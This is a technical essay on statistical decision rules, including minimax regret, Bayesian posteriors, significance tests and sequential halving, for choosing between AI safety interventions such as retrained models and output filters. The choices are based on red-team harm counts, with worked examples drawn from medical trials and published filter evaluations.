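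Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, solve the case where one option has been tested and the other has not, the only case of unequal samples for which they found an exact formula. Under their rule, the developer deploys the tested option with a probability equal to its observed share of harmless responses, and otherwise deploys the untested one.

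The first half of the proof finds the rule's largest regret. Let p be A's harm rate and c be C's. A's observed share of harmless responses averages 1 − p, so over repeated samples the developer deploys A with probability 1 − p and C with probability p.

If C is safer than A, regret = (1 − p)(p − c), which is largest when c = 0.

If C is more harmful than A, regret = p(c − p), which is largest when c = 1.

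Both expressions have the same maximum, p(1 − p). This is largest when A's harm rate is 50%, where it equals 1/4, or 25 percentage points.

The second half shows that no rule can do better. Suppose the opponent in the minimax-regret game sets A's harm rate at 50% and tosses a coin to decide whether C always causes harm or never does. Tests of A provide no information about C, so whatever the results, each option has an expected harm rate of 50%. Someone who knew the result of the toss would deploy C if it never causes harm and A otherwise, for an average harm rate of 25%. Every rule therefore has an average regret of 25 points against this opponent, so its maximum regret is at least 25 points.

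The number of tests on A does not appear in the proof. A single attempt is enough to halve the maximum regret from 50 points to 25, and a million more would not lower it further. Under this rule, the expected regret at any given pair of harm rates is also the same after one attempt as after a million.

More tests of A can raise the maximum regret of a developer who does not randomise. Under a uniform prior, C's expected rate of harmful outputs is 50%, so the developer deploys A whenever fewer than half of its outputs were harmful. This rule's maximum regret is 25 points with one attempt on A, about 33 with 20 attempts and about 42 with 200. The extra tests make the developer's choice easier to predict, and the opponent can exploit that by setting A's rate a little below 50% and C's at zero.

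The theorem makes much less difference at the harm rates developers see. After A produces 4 harmful outputs in 200, the rule deploys A with probability 98% and C with probability 2%. If A's true rate is 2%, the rule's maximum regret is 1.96 percentage points, compared with 2 for always deploying A.

Other rules can achieve the same maximum regret. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when even unlimited data would leave a wide enough range of uncertainty, infinitely many rules are minimax-regret. All of them randomise for some results, and different ones can recommend quite different policies from the same data. They also prove that no rule in these problems does worse than another whatever the truth is, so the developer can't narrow the choice by discarding such rules. They propose using the rule that randomises least often. Similarly, a developer could deploy A outright after a result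 as good as 4 in 200, which risks a regret of only about 2 points, and randomise only when A's results are much worse.

### When C's harm rate has a range

Most developers can say more about C than that its harm rate is between 0% and 100%. Suppose they know that it lies between l and u, and that A's rate is p, somewhere inside that range. Let a be the probability of deploying A. If C is safer than A, the regret is largest when C's rate is l, and if C is more harmful, the regret is largest when C's rate is u:

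largest regret if C is safer = a(p − l)

largest regret if C is more harmful = (1 − a)(u − p)

Raising a increases the first and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Solving for a gives

probability of deploying A = (u − p)/(u − l)

maximum regret = (p − l)(u − p)/(u − l)

With p = 2% and a range of 0 to 10%, the developer deploys A with probability 80%, and the maximum regret is 1.6 percentage points. The maximum regret would be 2 points if the developer always deployed A and 8 points if it always deployed C. If the whole range lies below p, the developer deploys C, and if it lies above p, the developer deploys A. Setting l = 0 and u = 100% gives a probability of 1 − p for A, as in Guggenberger and Huang's theorem.

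The table compares the three rules when A's rate is 2%. The Bayes column assumes that every rate in C's range is equally likely.

| Range for C's harm rate | Minimax regret: chance of deploying A | Maximum regret (points) | Bayes rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 98% | 1.96 | A | A |
| 0 to 10% | 80% | 1.60 | A | A |
| 0 to 4% | 50% | 1.00 | Tie | A |
| 0 to 3% | 33% | 0.67 | C | A |
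| 0 to 1.5% | 0% | 0 | C | C |

The Bayes rule switches from A to C when the middle of C's range falls below A's rate. Under minimax regret, the probability of deploying C rises gradually as the upper limit of that range falls, so a small error in the limit changes the probability slightly instead of reversing the decision.

The formula assumes that the developer knows A's rate exactly. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) covers the case where the data are also noisy. The minimax-regret rule randomises only if the range that the data cannot narrow is large compared with the sampling noise. Otherwise, the test results already vary enough from sample to sample that the opponent cannot predict the choice, so the developer does not have to add unpredictability deliberately.

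### Options tested only in part

An option may have been tested on some kinds of attack and not on others. Manski analyses the equivalent problem in medicine, where some patients leave a trial before anyone measures their outcomes. Let v be the share of attacks that the tests cover and h the harm rate on that part. The harm rate on the rest could be anything, so the overall rate lies between

l = h × v and u = h × v + (1 − v)

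For two options, each with its own range, the same balancing of regrets gives

probability of deploying option 1 = (u₂ − l₁) / [(u₂ − l₁) + (u₁ − l₂)]

The formula applies when the ranges overlap. If they do not, the developer deploys the option with the lower range.

Suppose attackers use ten equally common kinds of attack. The current system S has a harm rate of 4% across all ten, and A has a rate of 2% on nine of them but has not been tested on the tenth. A's overall rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%, so under the rule the developer should keep S with a probability of 78%, even though A halves the harm on everything tested. That seems too cautious, and it results from assuming that A might fail every time on the tenth kind. If the developer can rule out a rate above 12% there, A's overall rate is at most 3%, and under the rule the developer should deploy A with certainty.

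Manski also shows that if the covered shares of the two options add up to 1 or less, the developer can put the observed rates into the formula and achieve minimax regret at any sample size. He notes that one observation on each treatment is then as good as observing everybody. A and C meet this condition, with shares of 1 and 0, and his formula reduces to deploying A with a probability equal to its observed share of harmless responses.

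Stoye works out how much extra tests are worth when the same part of the population is missing for both options. If the tests cover a share v of the population, the maximum regret cannot fall below (1 − v)/2, and it reaches that level after a finite number of tests. By his formula, if the tests of two options both leave out the same 10% of attacks, maximum regret reaches its 5-point minimum after about 64 attempts on each option, and more attempts of the same kind do not lower it. If the missing share is small enough for the sample size, the rule is the same as it would be with no gap. This holds for gaps of up to about 6% with 200 attempts on each option, and up to about 17% with 20. A developer who cannot say that the tests cover any minimum share is left choosing by coin toss.

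### Two untested options

A developer with more than one untested option may have no reason to randomise. *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments* (Stoye, 2007) finds that when three or more options could each turn out to be best, the minimax-regret rule may assign everyone to the same option.

Suppose the developer has a second untested combination, D, whose harm rate also lies between 0 and 10%, while A's is known to be 2%. Let a, c and d be the probabilities of deploying A, C and D. If C's harm rate is 0 and D's is 10%, the regret in percentage points is 2a + 10d. If the rates are swapped, it is 2a + 10c. The average of the two is 2a + 5(c + d), which is more than 2 unless a = 1, so at least one of them is also more than 2. Always deploying A therefore minimizes maximum regret, at 2 points.

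Without D, the developer would deploy C 20% of the time. Adding D reduces that probability to zero, although nothing about A or C has changed. This dependence on the list of options is a long-standing objection to minimax regret. A developer who uses the rule should include only options it would actually deploy, because adding a speculative variant could change the choice among the others.

### Splitting the traffic

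The developer could split the traffic 80 to 20 between A and C instead of choosing one at random. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, compares this kind of split to spreading money across investments. He imagines a fatal disease with two proposed treatments, one of which works, and no time to find out which. Giving everybody the same treatment saves either the whole community or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the community is certain to save half. He thinks a reasonable person could argue for either.

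A split has the same expected regret as a random choice but avoids the chance of a large one. If C's harm rate turns out to be 10%, a random choice gives a 20% chance of a regret of 8 points, and a split gives a certain regret of 1.6. This matters to a developer for whom doubling a regret makes it more than twice as bad. With squared regret as the loss, the best split is still 80 to 20, but a developer who must choose one option for everybody should deploy A with a probability of 94%. More generally, *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) finds that penalising large regrets favours a split even when enough data would reveal the better option. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds the same when no amount of data would reveal it, however narrow the remaining range of possible values.

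The developer can also act on the results of the split. In Manski's example, if some people fall ill later, the first wave of patients shows which treatment works and the second wave can receive it. A developer who can recognise harmful outputs in real traffic could likewise adjust the 20% share as evidence about C comes in.

Splitting traffic treats a probability as a share of the population, which Montiel Olea and colleagues note is valid only if what happens to one person has no effect on others. Economists usually assume this by default, but attackers can break the assumption. An attacker who can open new accounts until one of them reaches C, and can tell when it does, faces C's harm rate on every attempt. If that rate is 10%, the regret from such attackers is 8 points instead of 1.6. Harm can also spread after a single success, for example when an attacker publishes the instructions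 the system produced. Splitting traffic therefore suits harms that mostly affect the user in the conversation, such as bad medical advice, better than weapons information that one determined attacker could extract and share.

Users may also object to being assigned different levels of protection at random. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2025) discusses this possible preference for equal treatment. Manski's *Adaptive partial policy innovation* finds that when the best policy is uncertain, the minimax-regret allocation is always a split unless there are large fixed costs or ethical objections of this kind. Developers would also face fixed costs, since they would have to maintain and monitor two systems.

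### Options that might be catastrophic

A stronger objection is that no developer should take any chance on a system that might be catastrophic. Minimax regret does assign C some probability whenever C might be better than A, however bad the worst case is. But the developer gives up very little by refusing. Always deploying A has a maximum regret of p − l, and randomising reduces it by

(p − l)² / (u − l)

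With p = 2% and a range of 0 to 10%, the maximum regret falls by 0.4 points. If C's worst case were instead a loss of 1,000 points, ten times worse than a system whose every output is harmful in the ordinary way, the rule would give C a probability of 0.2% and reduce the maximum regret from 2 points to 1.996. The worse the possible catastrophe, the less the developer gains by taking the chance, so a ban on gambling with such options would barely raise the maximum regret.

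This argument works only if the catastrophe is possible with C and not with A. 200 attempts would almost certainly not reveal a disaster that happens once in 100,000 uses, so a developer who assumes that the familiar or tested option is safe may be wrong. If the same disaster could happen with A, and C's filter might prevent it, refusing to deploy C is also a gamble. Both options then have very bad worst cases, and a ban on gambling does not help the developer choose between them.

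### Where a prior or a range can come from

The most direct evidence about C comes from its components. If the developer had added the filter to A without retraining, C's rate would lie between 0 and A's 2%. Under the formula, the developer would then be certain to deploy C if harm were the only consideration. A developer could also estimate C's rate by assuming that the filter blocks the same share of A's harmful outputs as of S's. With the Beta(1, 19) estimate of 2.5% for B and S's known 4%, the filter lets through about five-eighths of harmful outputs, which would reduce A's 2.27% to about 1.4%. That may be too optimistic, because the attacks that still work on the retrained model may be the ones that the filter misses.

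Retraining widens the range of possible rates for C. If the developer is confident that retraining left the model no worse than the original, C's rate is at most 4%, the rate S has without a filter. Under the minimax-regret rule, the developer then deploys A and C with equal probability. A developer who cannot rule out that retraining made the model worse might use a range of 0 to 10%.

Results from similar interventions can narrow the range of possible rates for an untested one. A Bayesian developer can fit a prior to past combinations of training and filtering. For minimax regret, Montiel Olea and colleagues use the example of a government that has results for a policy in other countries and is willing to limit how much the policy's effect can change with a given difference between countries. Each result then gives a range for the untested case, and the true value must lie in all of the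 ranges. Suppose the developer thinks that C's rate is within 3 points of A's 2%, and within 2.5 points of an earlier combination's 3.5%. The first comparison gives 0 to 5% and the second gives 1 to 6%, so C's rate lies between 1% and 5%. Under the minimax-regret rule, the developer deploys A with a probability of 75%, and the maximum regret is 0.75 points.

The result depends on those limits, which cannot be estimated from the data on A. Dominitz and Manski show how much such limits matter in election polling. In one US poll in May 2024, fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. Without any assumption about the people who did not respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. If support among respondents and nonrespondents differed by at most 5 points, the range would be about 49% to 59%. Dominitz and Manski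 suggest that pollsters could find credible limits by following up with people who did not respond and comparing polls with election results. They are more sceptical of priors, because there is often no credible basis for choosing one. A developer could similarly look for credible limits by testing some past combinations and recording how far their harm rates were from those of their components.

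Expert opinion is another possible source of evidence. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures, including some that resemble A and B. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 84% agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would effectively reduce the risk, compared with about 46% for training models to be harmless and half for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

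These ratings cannot be used directly as a prior. An expert who strongly agrees that filters work might expect them to block half of harmful outputs or 99%, and the survey did not measure which. The experts also rated the measures on the assumption that they were legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry. The experts chose their preferred combinations of measures, but the results show only how often they picked each one, so they do not show whether a filter still helps once a model has been retrained. At most, the survey supports a rough ranking of filters above harmlessness training for preventing weapons-related misuse.

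A developer using expert judgement for C should ask for numbers on the scale of its own red-team test, such as the lowest and highest harm rates that would not surprise the expert. The developer can then ask the same experts about options it is about to test, and see how often the true rate falls inside their ranges. If it falls outside three times out of ten, the ranges are too narrow to use as l and u, and the developer should widen them before applying the formula.

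## Where the rules disagree and what their errors cost

The developer has observed 4 harmful outputs in 200 attempts on A and none in 20 on B. It knows that S has a 4% rate of harmful outputs, and it has no data on C. Depending on the rule, it deploys A, deploys B, keeps S, or chooses at random between A and C.

| Rule | Choice | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest observed rate | B | Treats 0 in 20 as a rate of 0%, and leaves C out |
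| Posterior mean, uniform prior | A | Lets B's rate be anything, with an average of 50% before testing |
| Posterior mean, Beta(1, 19) | A, narrowly | Expects 5%, with the weight of 20 attempts |
| Posterior mean, Beta(0.5, 9.5) | B | Expects 5%, with the weight of 10 attempts |
| Posterior mean, B's rate uniform between 0 and 4% | B | Assumes that adding a filter to S cannot increase harm |
| Approximate minimax regret, comparing S, A and B in pairs | A | Guards against a high rate behind B's small sample |
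| Minimax regret between A and C, with C between 0 and 10% | A with probability 80%, C with 20% | Gives weight to the chance that C is better |
| Worst case | S | Accepts only a guaranteed rate |
| Leave S only for an option whose 95% upper bound is below 4% | S | Puts the burden of proof on new options |
| Lowest posterior mean among options with at most a 5% chance of exceeding a 5% limit, Beta(1, 19) | A | Excludes B, whose chance is 13.5% |

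The fifth row matters most for the choice between A and B. With the uniform prior, B's estimated harm rate is 4.5%, because that prior gives a rate of 30% the same weight as one of 3%. But B only filters the output of S, so its rate under the same attacks cannot be above 4%. If the developer spreads the prior for B evenly between 0 and 4%, B's posterior mean is 1.7%, against 2.5% for A. The twenty attempts change B's estimate only slightly, since it was 2% before any testing. What the developer knows about filters therefore decides the choice, at least if only harm matters and attackers don't adapt to the filter.

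The upper-bound rule does not account for the fact that S cannot be safer than B. B would need 74 clean attempts to get its upper bound below 4%, and until then the rule favors keeping S. Rejecting A is easier to justify, because retraining could have made the model worse. A's upper bound is 4.5%, and it would have been below 4% with three harmful outputs instead of four.

### The cost of picking the wrong option

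With two options, a rule's expected regret is the chance of picking the worse one times the gap between them. Manski and Tetenov (2015) point out in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules* that expected regret therefore gives equal weight to wrongly adopting a new option and wrongly keeping an old one.

Suppose two options have true harm rates of 0.5% and 1%, and the developer makes 500 attempts on each. The expected counts are 2.5 and 5 harmful outputs. The safer option produces more harmful outputs about 13% of the time, and the two tie about 10% of the time. A developer who picks the option with the lower count and tosses a coin for ties chooses the worse option about 18% of the time. The expected regret is 18% × 0.5 = 0.09 percentage points, or nine extra harmful outputs per 10,000 attempts. Without any tests, choosing by coin toss would give an expected regret of 0.25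 percentage points.

With the 3,679 attempts per option that a conventional test needs for 80% power, the developer would choose wrongly only 0.6% of the time by picking the option with the lower count. At that sample size, the true gap is 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.5, standard errors, and the choice is wrong only if chance reverses the whole gap.

Now suppose the 1% option is the current system, and the developer switches only if a one-sided test at the 5% level shows that the other is better.

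| Attempts on each option | Lower count: chance of error | Expected regret (points) | 5% test: chance of keeping the worse system | Expected regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18% | 0.09 | 77% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.05 | 64% | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 3% | 0.02 | 43% | 0.21 |
| 3,679 | 0.6% | 0.003 | 20% | 0.10 |

The test has about the same expected regret with 3,679 attempts per option as the lower count has with 500.

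The test does better if the new option is the worse one. With 500 attempts on each option and the rates swapped, a developer using the test would adopt the worse system about 0.5% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.003 points, while one choosing the option with the lower count would still err 18% of the time. If these were the only two possibilities, a developer who wanted to keep the larger of the two expected losses as small as possible should prefer the test only if a harmful switch counts more than about four times as much as a missed improvement. The test becomes harder to justify with more data, and at 3,679 attempts on each option a harmful switch would have to count more than about thirty times as much.

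### Manski and Tetenov's case against tests

Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, make the same comparison over all possible death rates. For a trial with 100 patients on each treatment, about the size of the lopinavir–ritonavir trial, they compare prescribing the new drug only if a two-sided 5% test favours it with prescribing whichever treatment had fewer deaths.

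If the death rate is 25% with standard care and 15% with the drug, the test misses the improvement in 57.4% of trials, for an expected loss of 5.7 percentage points. If the drug's rate is 20%, the test misses the improvement in 86.8% of trials, while the rule of picking the treatment with fewer deaths selects the drug in 78.8%. Across all death rates, the maximum regret is 7.1 points for the test and 1.2 for the simpler rule. A trial would need 4,000 patients on each treatment to reduce the test's maximum regret to 1.15 points.

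Those maximum values come from death rates near 50%, but the earlier comparison at 0.5% and 1% gives a similar result, so the argument does not depend on such high rates.

A real trial also supports the argument. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* reanalyzes a trial that was large enough for conventional significance, using fewer patients. As the sample shrank, the main result became less likely to be significant, but the conclusion about whether to adopt the treatment barely changed. This is only one trial, and its treatment both saved money and improved health. The results might differ for a treatment with a less clear advantage.

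Tests also provide no rule for choosing among several options, because testing theory covers only a choice between two hypotheses, as Manski and Tetenov (2015) point out. If both A and B had passed a test against S, the developer would still need another rule to choose between them.

Manski and Tetenov accept that placing the burden of proof on a new treatment may be reasonable when standard care is known to work well. The developer's S only partly meets this condition, because a harm rate can be well measured without being low. Their case for treating both options alike in the COVID trials also assumes that the researchers chose the treatments carefully, had no financial conflict of interest and reported every outcome that matters to patients. A developer has a financial interest in shipping its new model, which is a reason to want stronger evidence, especially if the red-team test leaves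 out some kinds of harm.

### Counting a harmful switch more heavily

Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, offers a way to keep the burden of proof and choose its size openly. He gives different weights to the regret from adopting an inferior innovation (Type I regret) and the regret from rejecting a superior one (Type II regret). He then derives the best rule for choosing between a known status quo and an innovation tested on a finite sample.

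For a choice between S at 4% and A after 200 attempts, the rule is a cutoff on the number of harmful outputs from A. The table shows the largest regret of each kind for five cutoffs. The last column gives the weight on a harmful switch that would make the two largest regrets equal.

| Deploy A after at most | Largest regret from switching to a worse A (points) | Largest regret from rejecting a better A (points) | Weight that balances them |
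|---|---|---|---|
| 7 harmful outputs | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 30 |
| 3 (the 5% test) | 0.01 | 1.16 | 116 |

A developer who uses the 5% test acts as if one extra harmful output caused by switching were as bad as more than a hundred that switching would have prevented. Few people would choose that ratio if asked directly. A had four harmful outputs, so a developer should deploy it even if a harmful switch counts thirty times as much as a missed improvement.

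Tetenov's weights apply to the average harm rate. If A is safer overall but fails on some prompts that S handled, switching from S to A causes no Type I regret. A developer who worries about such new failures needs a loss function like Christy and Kowalski's, which counts them separately.

A stable system also has value that red-team tests do not measure. The developer knows how S fails, customers have built products on it, and the staff who monitor it know what to look for. The developer can express this value in points of harm rate. Under the Beta(1, 19) prior, A's expected improvement over S is 1.7 points, so the developer should switch if it values S's stability at less than that.

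A significance test is a poor substitute for a switching cost because the improvement it requires shrinks as the sample grows, while the value of stability does not fall when the developer runs more tests. With 200 attempts, A needs an observed rate of at most 1.5% to pass against S, which is 2.5 points below S's rate. With 2,000 attempts it needs at most 3.25%, and with 20,000 about 3.8%.

The best significance level can also depend on how many people the decision affects. In a health-economic model from *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, the optimal level fell as the population grew, and for fewer than about 3,000 people the best choice was to approve the treatment without a trial, based on the prior alone. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about costs and benefits, including a prior under which the treatment was expected to be worth more than it cost.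 But they suggest that 5% is unlikely to be right for both an internal tool and a chatbot with a billion users.

Tests are also useful when the people proposing an intervention gain from its adoption. Suppose a team pays $5,000 to test a filter and would gain the equivalent of $100,000 if the company deployed it. If a useless filter passes more than 5% of the time, submitting useless filters is profitable on average. Under the lower-count rule, a useless filter wins about half the time, so the team would have a strong incentive to keep submitting them. A strict enough test removes that incentive. This argument for testing applies better to a regulator, or a central safety group that reviews other teams' work, than to a team choosing among its own options in good faith.

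### Cautious rules in recent experiments

Two studies from 2026 measure the losses from using cautious rules. Both compare a rule that takes the best estimate with one that requires protection against a bad result, though neither is about harmful outputs.

Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, study choices with a limit on a cumulative total, such as the number of treatments a patient receives. Their rule picks the strategy with the best outcome among those whose estimated probability of exceeding the limit is below a chosen tolerance. They compare it with a rule that only requires the average total to stay within the limit.

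Two systems with the same average number of incidents can differ greatly in risk. Suppose each has a 50% chance of a serious incident in each of two months, so both average one incident. In the first system, a single weakness causes incidents in both months or in neither, so the chance of two incidents is 50%. In the second, the months are independent, and the chance is 25%. A company that has promised no more than one incident should prefer the second system.

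The main test used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 21 candidate strategies and 15% random error in the estimates. Kim and Jang measured regret as the shortfall in survival, in percentage points, from the best strategy whose average total stayed within the limit.

| Limit of 12 treatments | Regret (points of survival) | Chance that the chosen strategy exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average must stay within the limit | 3.5 | 42.7% |
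| At most a 20% chance of exceeding it | 26.6 | 12.6% |

Much of the 26.6-point regret comes from the stricter limit and would remain even with perfect estimates, because the benchmark does not have to meet the tolerance. Loosening the tolerance from 20% to 40% cut the regret to 8.9 points. A developer setting such a tolerance should therefore compare several values before choosing one.

The guarantee also weakens when the estimates are systematically too low. The cautious rule never chose a strategy whose true average was over the limit when estimates were 10% too low, but it did so 0.7% of the time at 30%, 9.2% at 40% and 33.1% at 50%. Safety tests have a similar problem when judges miss harm. In the comparison of automated judges on 1,040 responses, the HarmBench classifier understated the human-labelled harm rate by about 30%.

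With a finite sample, the true chance of exceeding the limit can be higher than the tolerance ε. Kim and Jang prove that, with probability 1 − η, it is at most ε + δ for every strategy that the rule admits, where

δ = √[ln(2G/η) / (2n)]

G is the number of candidates and n is the number of independent samples. With 17 candidates, 349 people and η = 5%, δ is about 0.10, so a tolerance of 20% guarantees only an upper limit of about 30%.

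The second study, *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is closer to an AI developer's problem. In best-of-N sampling, which requires no retraining, a model writes N answers to a prompt, a second model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. A larger N usually helps if the scores are accurate, but if they are not, it selects answers that the scorer overrates. Each value of N is a possible intervention, and N = 1 is the current system.

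Schweisthal and colleagues compare two rules. Value maximisation picks the N with the highest estimated performance. Safe improvement calculates a lower confidence bound on each N's improvement over N = 1, picks the N with the highest bound, and keeps N = 1 if no bound is above zero. The bounds hold for all values of N at once, which protects against the winner's curse.

They tried both rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three small language models and two scoring models. Skywork was a reliable scorer and OASST was less reliable. The table shows the change in accuracy from N = 1, averaged over 100 repetitions, using their main estimator.

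| Language model and scorer | Value maximisation (points) | Safe improvement (points) | Best result of any method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, OASST | +4.51 | +3.98 | +4.84 |
| Llama, OASST | −0.09 | −0.05 | +0.33 |
| Qwen, OASST | −0.82 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Gemma, Skywork | +22.91 | +20.57 | +23.71 |
| Llama, Skywork | +15.07 | +14.12 | +15.92 |
| Qwen, Skywork | +2.91 | +2.23 | +3.11 |

With Qwen and the less reliable scorer, N = 1 was the best choice. Value maximisation picked something worse in 73% of repetitions, and safe improvement did so in 14%. Schweisthal and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to confidence intervals that were too narrow at large N. They present the result as evidence for safe improvement, and it does support that rule if the aim is never to make the system worse.

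Value maximisation has lower regret than safe improvement. Its largest shortfall from the best result in the table is 0.85 points, compared with 3.14, and its average gain over the six settings is 7.4 points, compared with 6.8. Safe improvement's caution gives up even more gain when the estimates are noisy. With a less precise estimator, safe improvement gained 16.17 points for Gemma and Skywork, while value maximisation gained 21.86.

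A developer would have to decide whether a drop in accuracy that users notice is worse than an equal gain that they never receive. If it is, the developer can give the drop more weight in the loss function, as in Tetenov's approach. Six settings are too few to show how often the cautious rule would help elsewhere, and a loss of safety may matter more than a few wrong answers in mathematics.

### Penalising large regrets

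Some developers want to avoid large mistakes of either kind, without favouring the current system. Manski and Tetenov (2007), in *Admissible treatment rules for a risk-averse planner with experimental data*, consider a planner for whom each further improvement in the success rate is worth less than the one before, an attitude they connect to the medical principle "First, do no harm". If this risk aversion is weak, the best rules still use a cutoff that switches everyone at once. If it is strong, the Bayes and minimax-regret rules both split people between the two treatments over a range of test results. Risk aversion can therefore lead to a gradual switch, which a significance test never produces.

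*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* applies the penalty to regret itself. Under squared regret, a mistake twice as large counts four times as much. In its opening example, a new treatment succeeds 100 times and fails 99 times. A success is worth +1, a failure −1, and the status quo 0. A rule that follows the observed average gives the treatment to everyone, but would give it to nobody if one success had been a failure. The squared-regret rule gives it to 54% of people in the first case and 46% in the second.

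In large samples, the minimax rule for squared regret is approximately

share given the new option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.46t))

where t is the estimated improvement divided by its standard error. If two options had 3 and 5 harmful outputs in 500 attempts each, t would be about 0.7, and the developer would send 85% of traffic to the first. For A against S, t is about 2 and A gets 99%, so the penalty hardly changes that decision.

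The split reduces the chance of a large mistake but raises average regret. With true rates of 0.5% and 1% and 500 attempts on each option, expected regret rises from 0.09 to about 0.11 points, while the chance of sending at least 95% of traffic to the worse option falls from 18% to under 2%. The paper reports the same pattern in a simulation with one noisy observation, where average regret rose from 0.159 to 0.209 and average squared regret fell from 0.159 to 0.113.

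Only a developer who can split the traffic can make this trade. A developer who has to choose one system for everyone could choose at random, using the formula as the probability, but a mistake would be just as large, and in this example the chance of making one would rise from 18% to a little over 20%. That developer does better by picking the system with the lower count.

### The rules on Anthropic's filters

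Cunningham and colleagues published counts for the four filter systems they tested, from 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries for the previous generation to 1 in 198,000 queries for the production version. A developer can use these counts to apply the rules to real safeguards.

A developer who picks the lowest observed rate chooses the production version, as does one who uses the posterior mean with the earlier prior based on the old filter's rate.

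A developer who requires a statistically significant improvement keeps the last-generation filter. The one-sided p-value against that filter is about 0.15 for the production version, 0.11 for the two-stage version and 0.25 for the exchange classifier, even when queries are treated as independent, which overstates the evidence.

The upper-bound rule gives a third answer if the developer treats the old filter's rate of 0.0187 per thousand queries as known. The 95% upper bound is 0.0240 for the production version, 0.0279 for the exchange classifier and 0.0185 for the two-stage version. Only the two-stage version's bound is below the old filter's rate, by about 1%. The two-stage version has a higher observed rate than the production version but a lower upper bound, because red-teamers tested it almost three times as much.

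None of these calculations accounts for the changes in testing between rounds, and vulnerabilities are only part of the loss. All three newer systems refused fewer ordinary requests than the old filter, and the two-stage and production versions cost much less to run. A developer who includes refusals and running costs in the loss therefore needs much less evidence about vulnerabilities to justify replacing the old filter with either of those two versions.

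## Dividing the budget among the options

A developer has made 200 attempts on training variant A, 20 on output filter B and none on C, which combines them, and must decide which options to test next. The simplest plan is to give every uncertain option the same total number of attempts. The current system S needs none, because the developer already knows that its harm rate is 4%. With 380 attempts left, the developer would make 180 on B and 200 on C, bringing each to 200, the same as A.

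### Equal division

In their 2015 paper on trial design, Manski and Tetenov prove a result that supports this plan. They derive upper limits on the maximum regret of the lowest-observed-rate rule. With n attempts on each of T options, the limits are

two or three options: 0.43 × (T − 1)/√n

four or more options: √(ln T / n)

For a fixed total number of attempts, the limits are lowest when every option gets the same number. In the proof's worst case, the best option is also the least tested, so moving attempts to the least-tested option lowers the limit.

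The true maximum regret is much lower than these limits. For two options with 200 attempts each, the limit is 3.0 percentage points and the true maximum is 0.85. To keep maximum regret at 1 point, 145 attempts on each of two options are enough, but the formula gives 1,840. For eight options with 200 attempts each, the limit is about 10 points, which is higher than the harm rates of most options a developer would consider deploying. The proof therefore makes equal division a reasonable default for a developer who knows nothing about the options, but it does not show that equal division minimises regret.

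The developer may also have to divide tests among products. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies a planner who compares two treatments and can choose a different one for each group of people. If outcomes vary equally in every group, minimax regret gives each group a sample proportional to its population share raised to the power 2/3. For a chatbot with 80% of the traffic and a coding tool with 20%, 1,600 attempts would split into about 1,145 and 455. The coding tool gets more than its traffic share because an extra attempt reduces uncertainty more when a product has fewer attempts. The sample should instead follow traffic shares if both products must run the same system, and be split equally if the developer wants to protect the worse-served product.

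### Sequential halving

Equal division gives weak options as many attempts as promising ones. Sequential halving, which Zohar Karnin, Tomer Koren and Oren Somekh proposed in 2013, divides the budget equally among rounds and drops the worse half of the options after each round. With eight options and 1,600 attempts, it runs three rounds of about 533 attempts each.

| Round | Options left | New attempts on each | Total on each |
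|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 66 | 66 |
| 2 | 4 | 133 | 199 |
| 3 | 2 | 266 | 465 |

The two finalists get 465 attempts each, compared with 200 under equal division. If one option has a harm rate of 2% and the other seven have 4%, equal division identifies the best one about 59% of the time. Halving identifies it about 65% of the time, even if the developer makes each cut using only that round's results, and lowers the expected regret from 0.83 to 0.70 percentage points. Pooling results across rounds should help further.

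Halving is weaker when harm is rare, because the developer makes the first cut with little evidence. An option with a 1% harm rate produces no harmful output in 66 attempts about half the time, and one with a 0.5% rate does so 72% of the time. Many options tie at zero, and the developer has to break the ties at random. If the best option has a rate of 0.5% and the other seven have 1%, the first round eliminates the best one 35% of the time. Over all three rounds, the developer identifies the best option 34% of the time with halving, compared with 29% with equal division and 12.5% with a random choice. A longer first round has limited benefit, since at 0.5% even 400 attempts produce only two harmful outputs on average.

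### Exploration sampling

The developer can also adjust the division gradually. *Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice* (Kasy and Sautmann, 2020) starts from Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that tests each option with a probability equal to its posterior probability of being the best. Thompson sampling suits experiments where the outcomes during the test matter, such as clinical trials, because it soon moves most participants to the treatment that seems best. It is less suited to making a final choice, because once one option looks best, the others get almost no further tests and the developer learns little more about whether one of them is better. In theory, the chance of a wrong final choice then shrinks much more slowly than if every option kept a fixed share of the tests.

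A red-team attempt that draws a harmful output does no damage if the developer contains the output, so there is no reason to avoid options that fail. Kasy and Sautmann's method, exploration sampling, gives option d a share of the next round proportional to

p_d × (1 − p_d)

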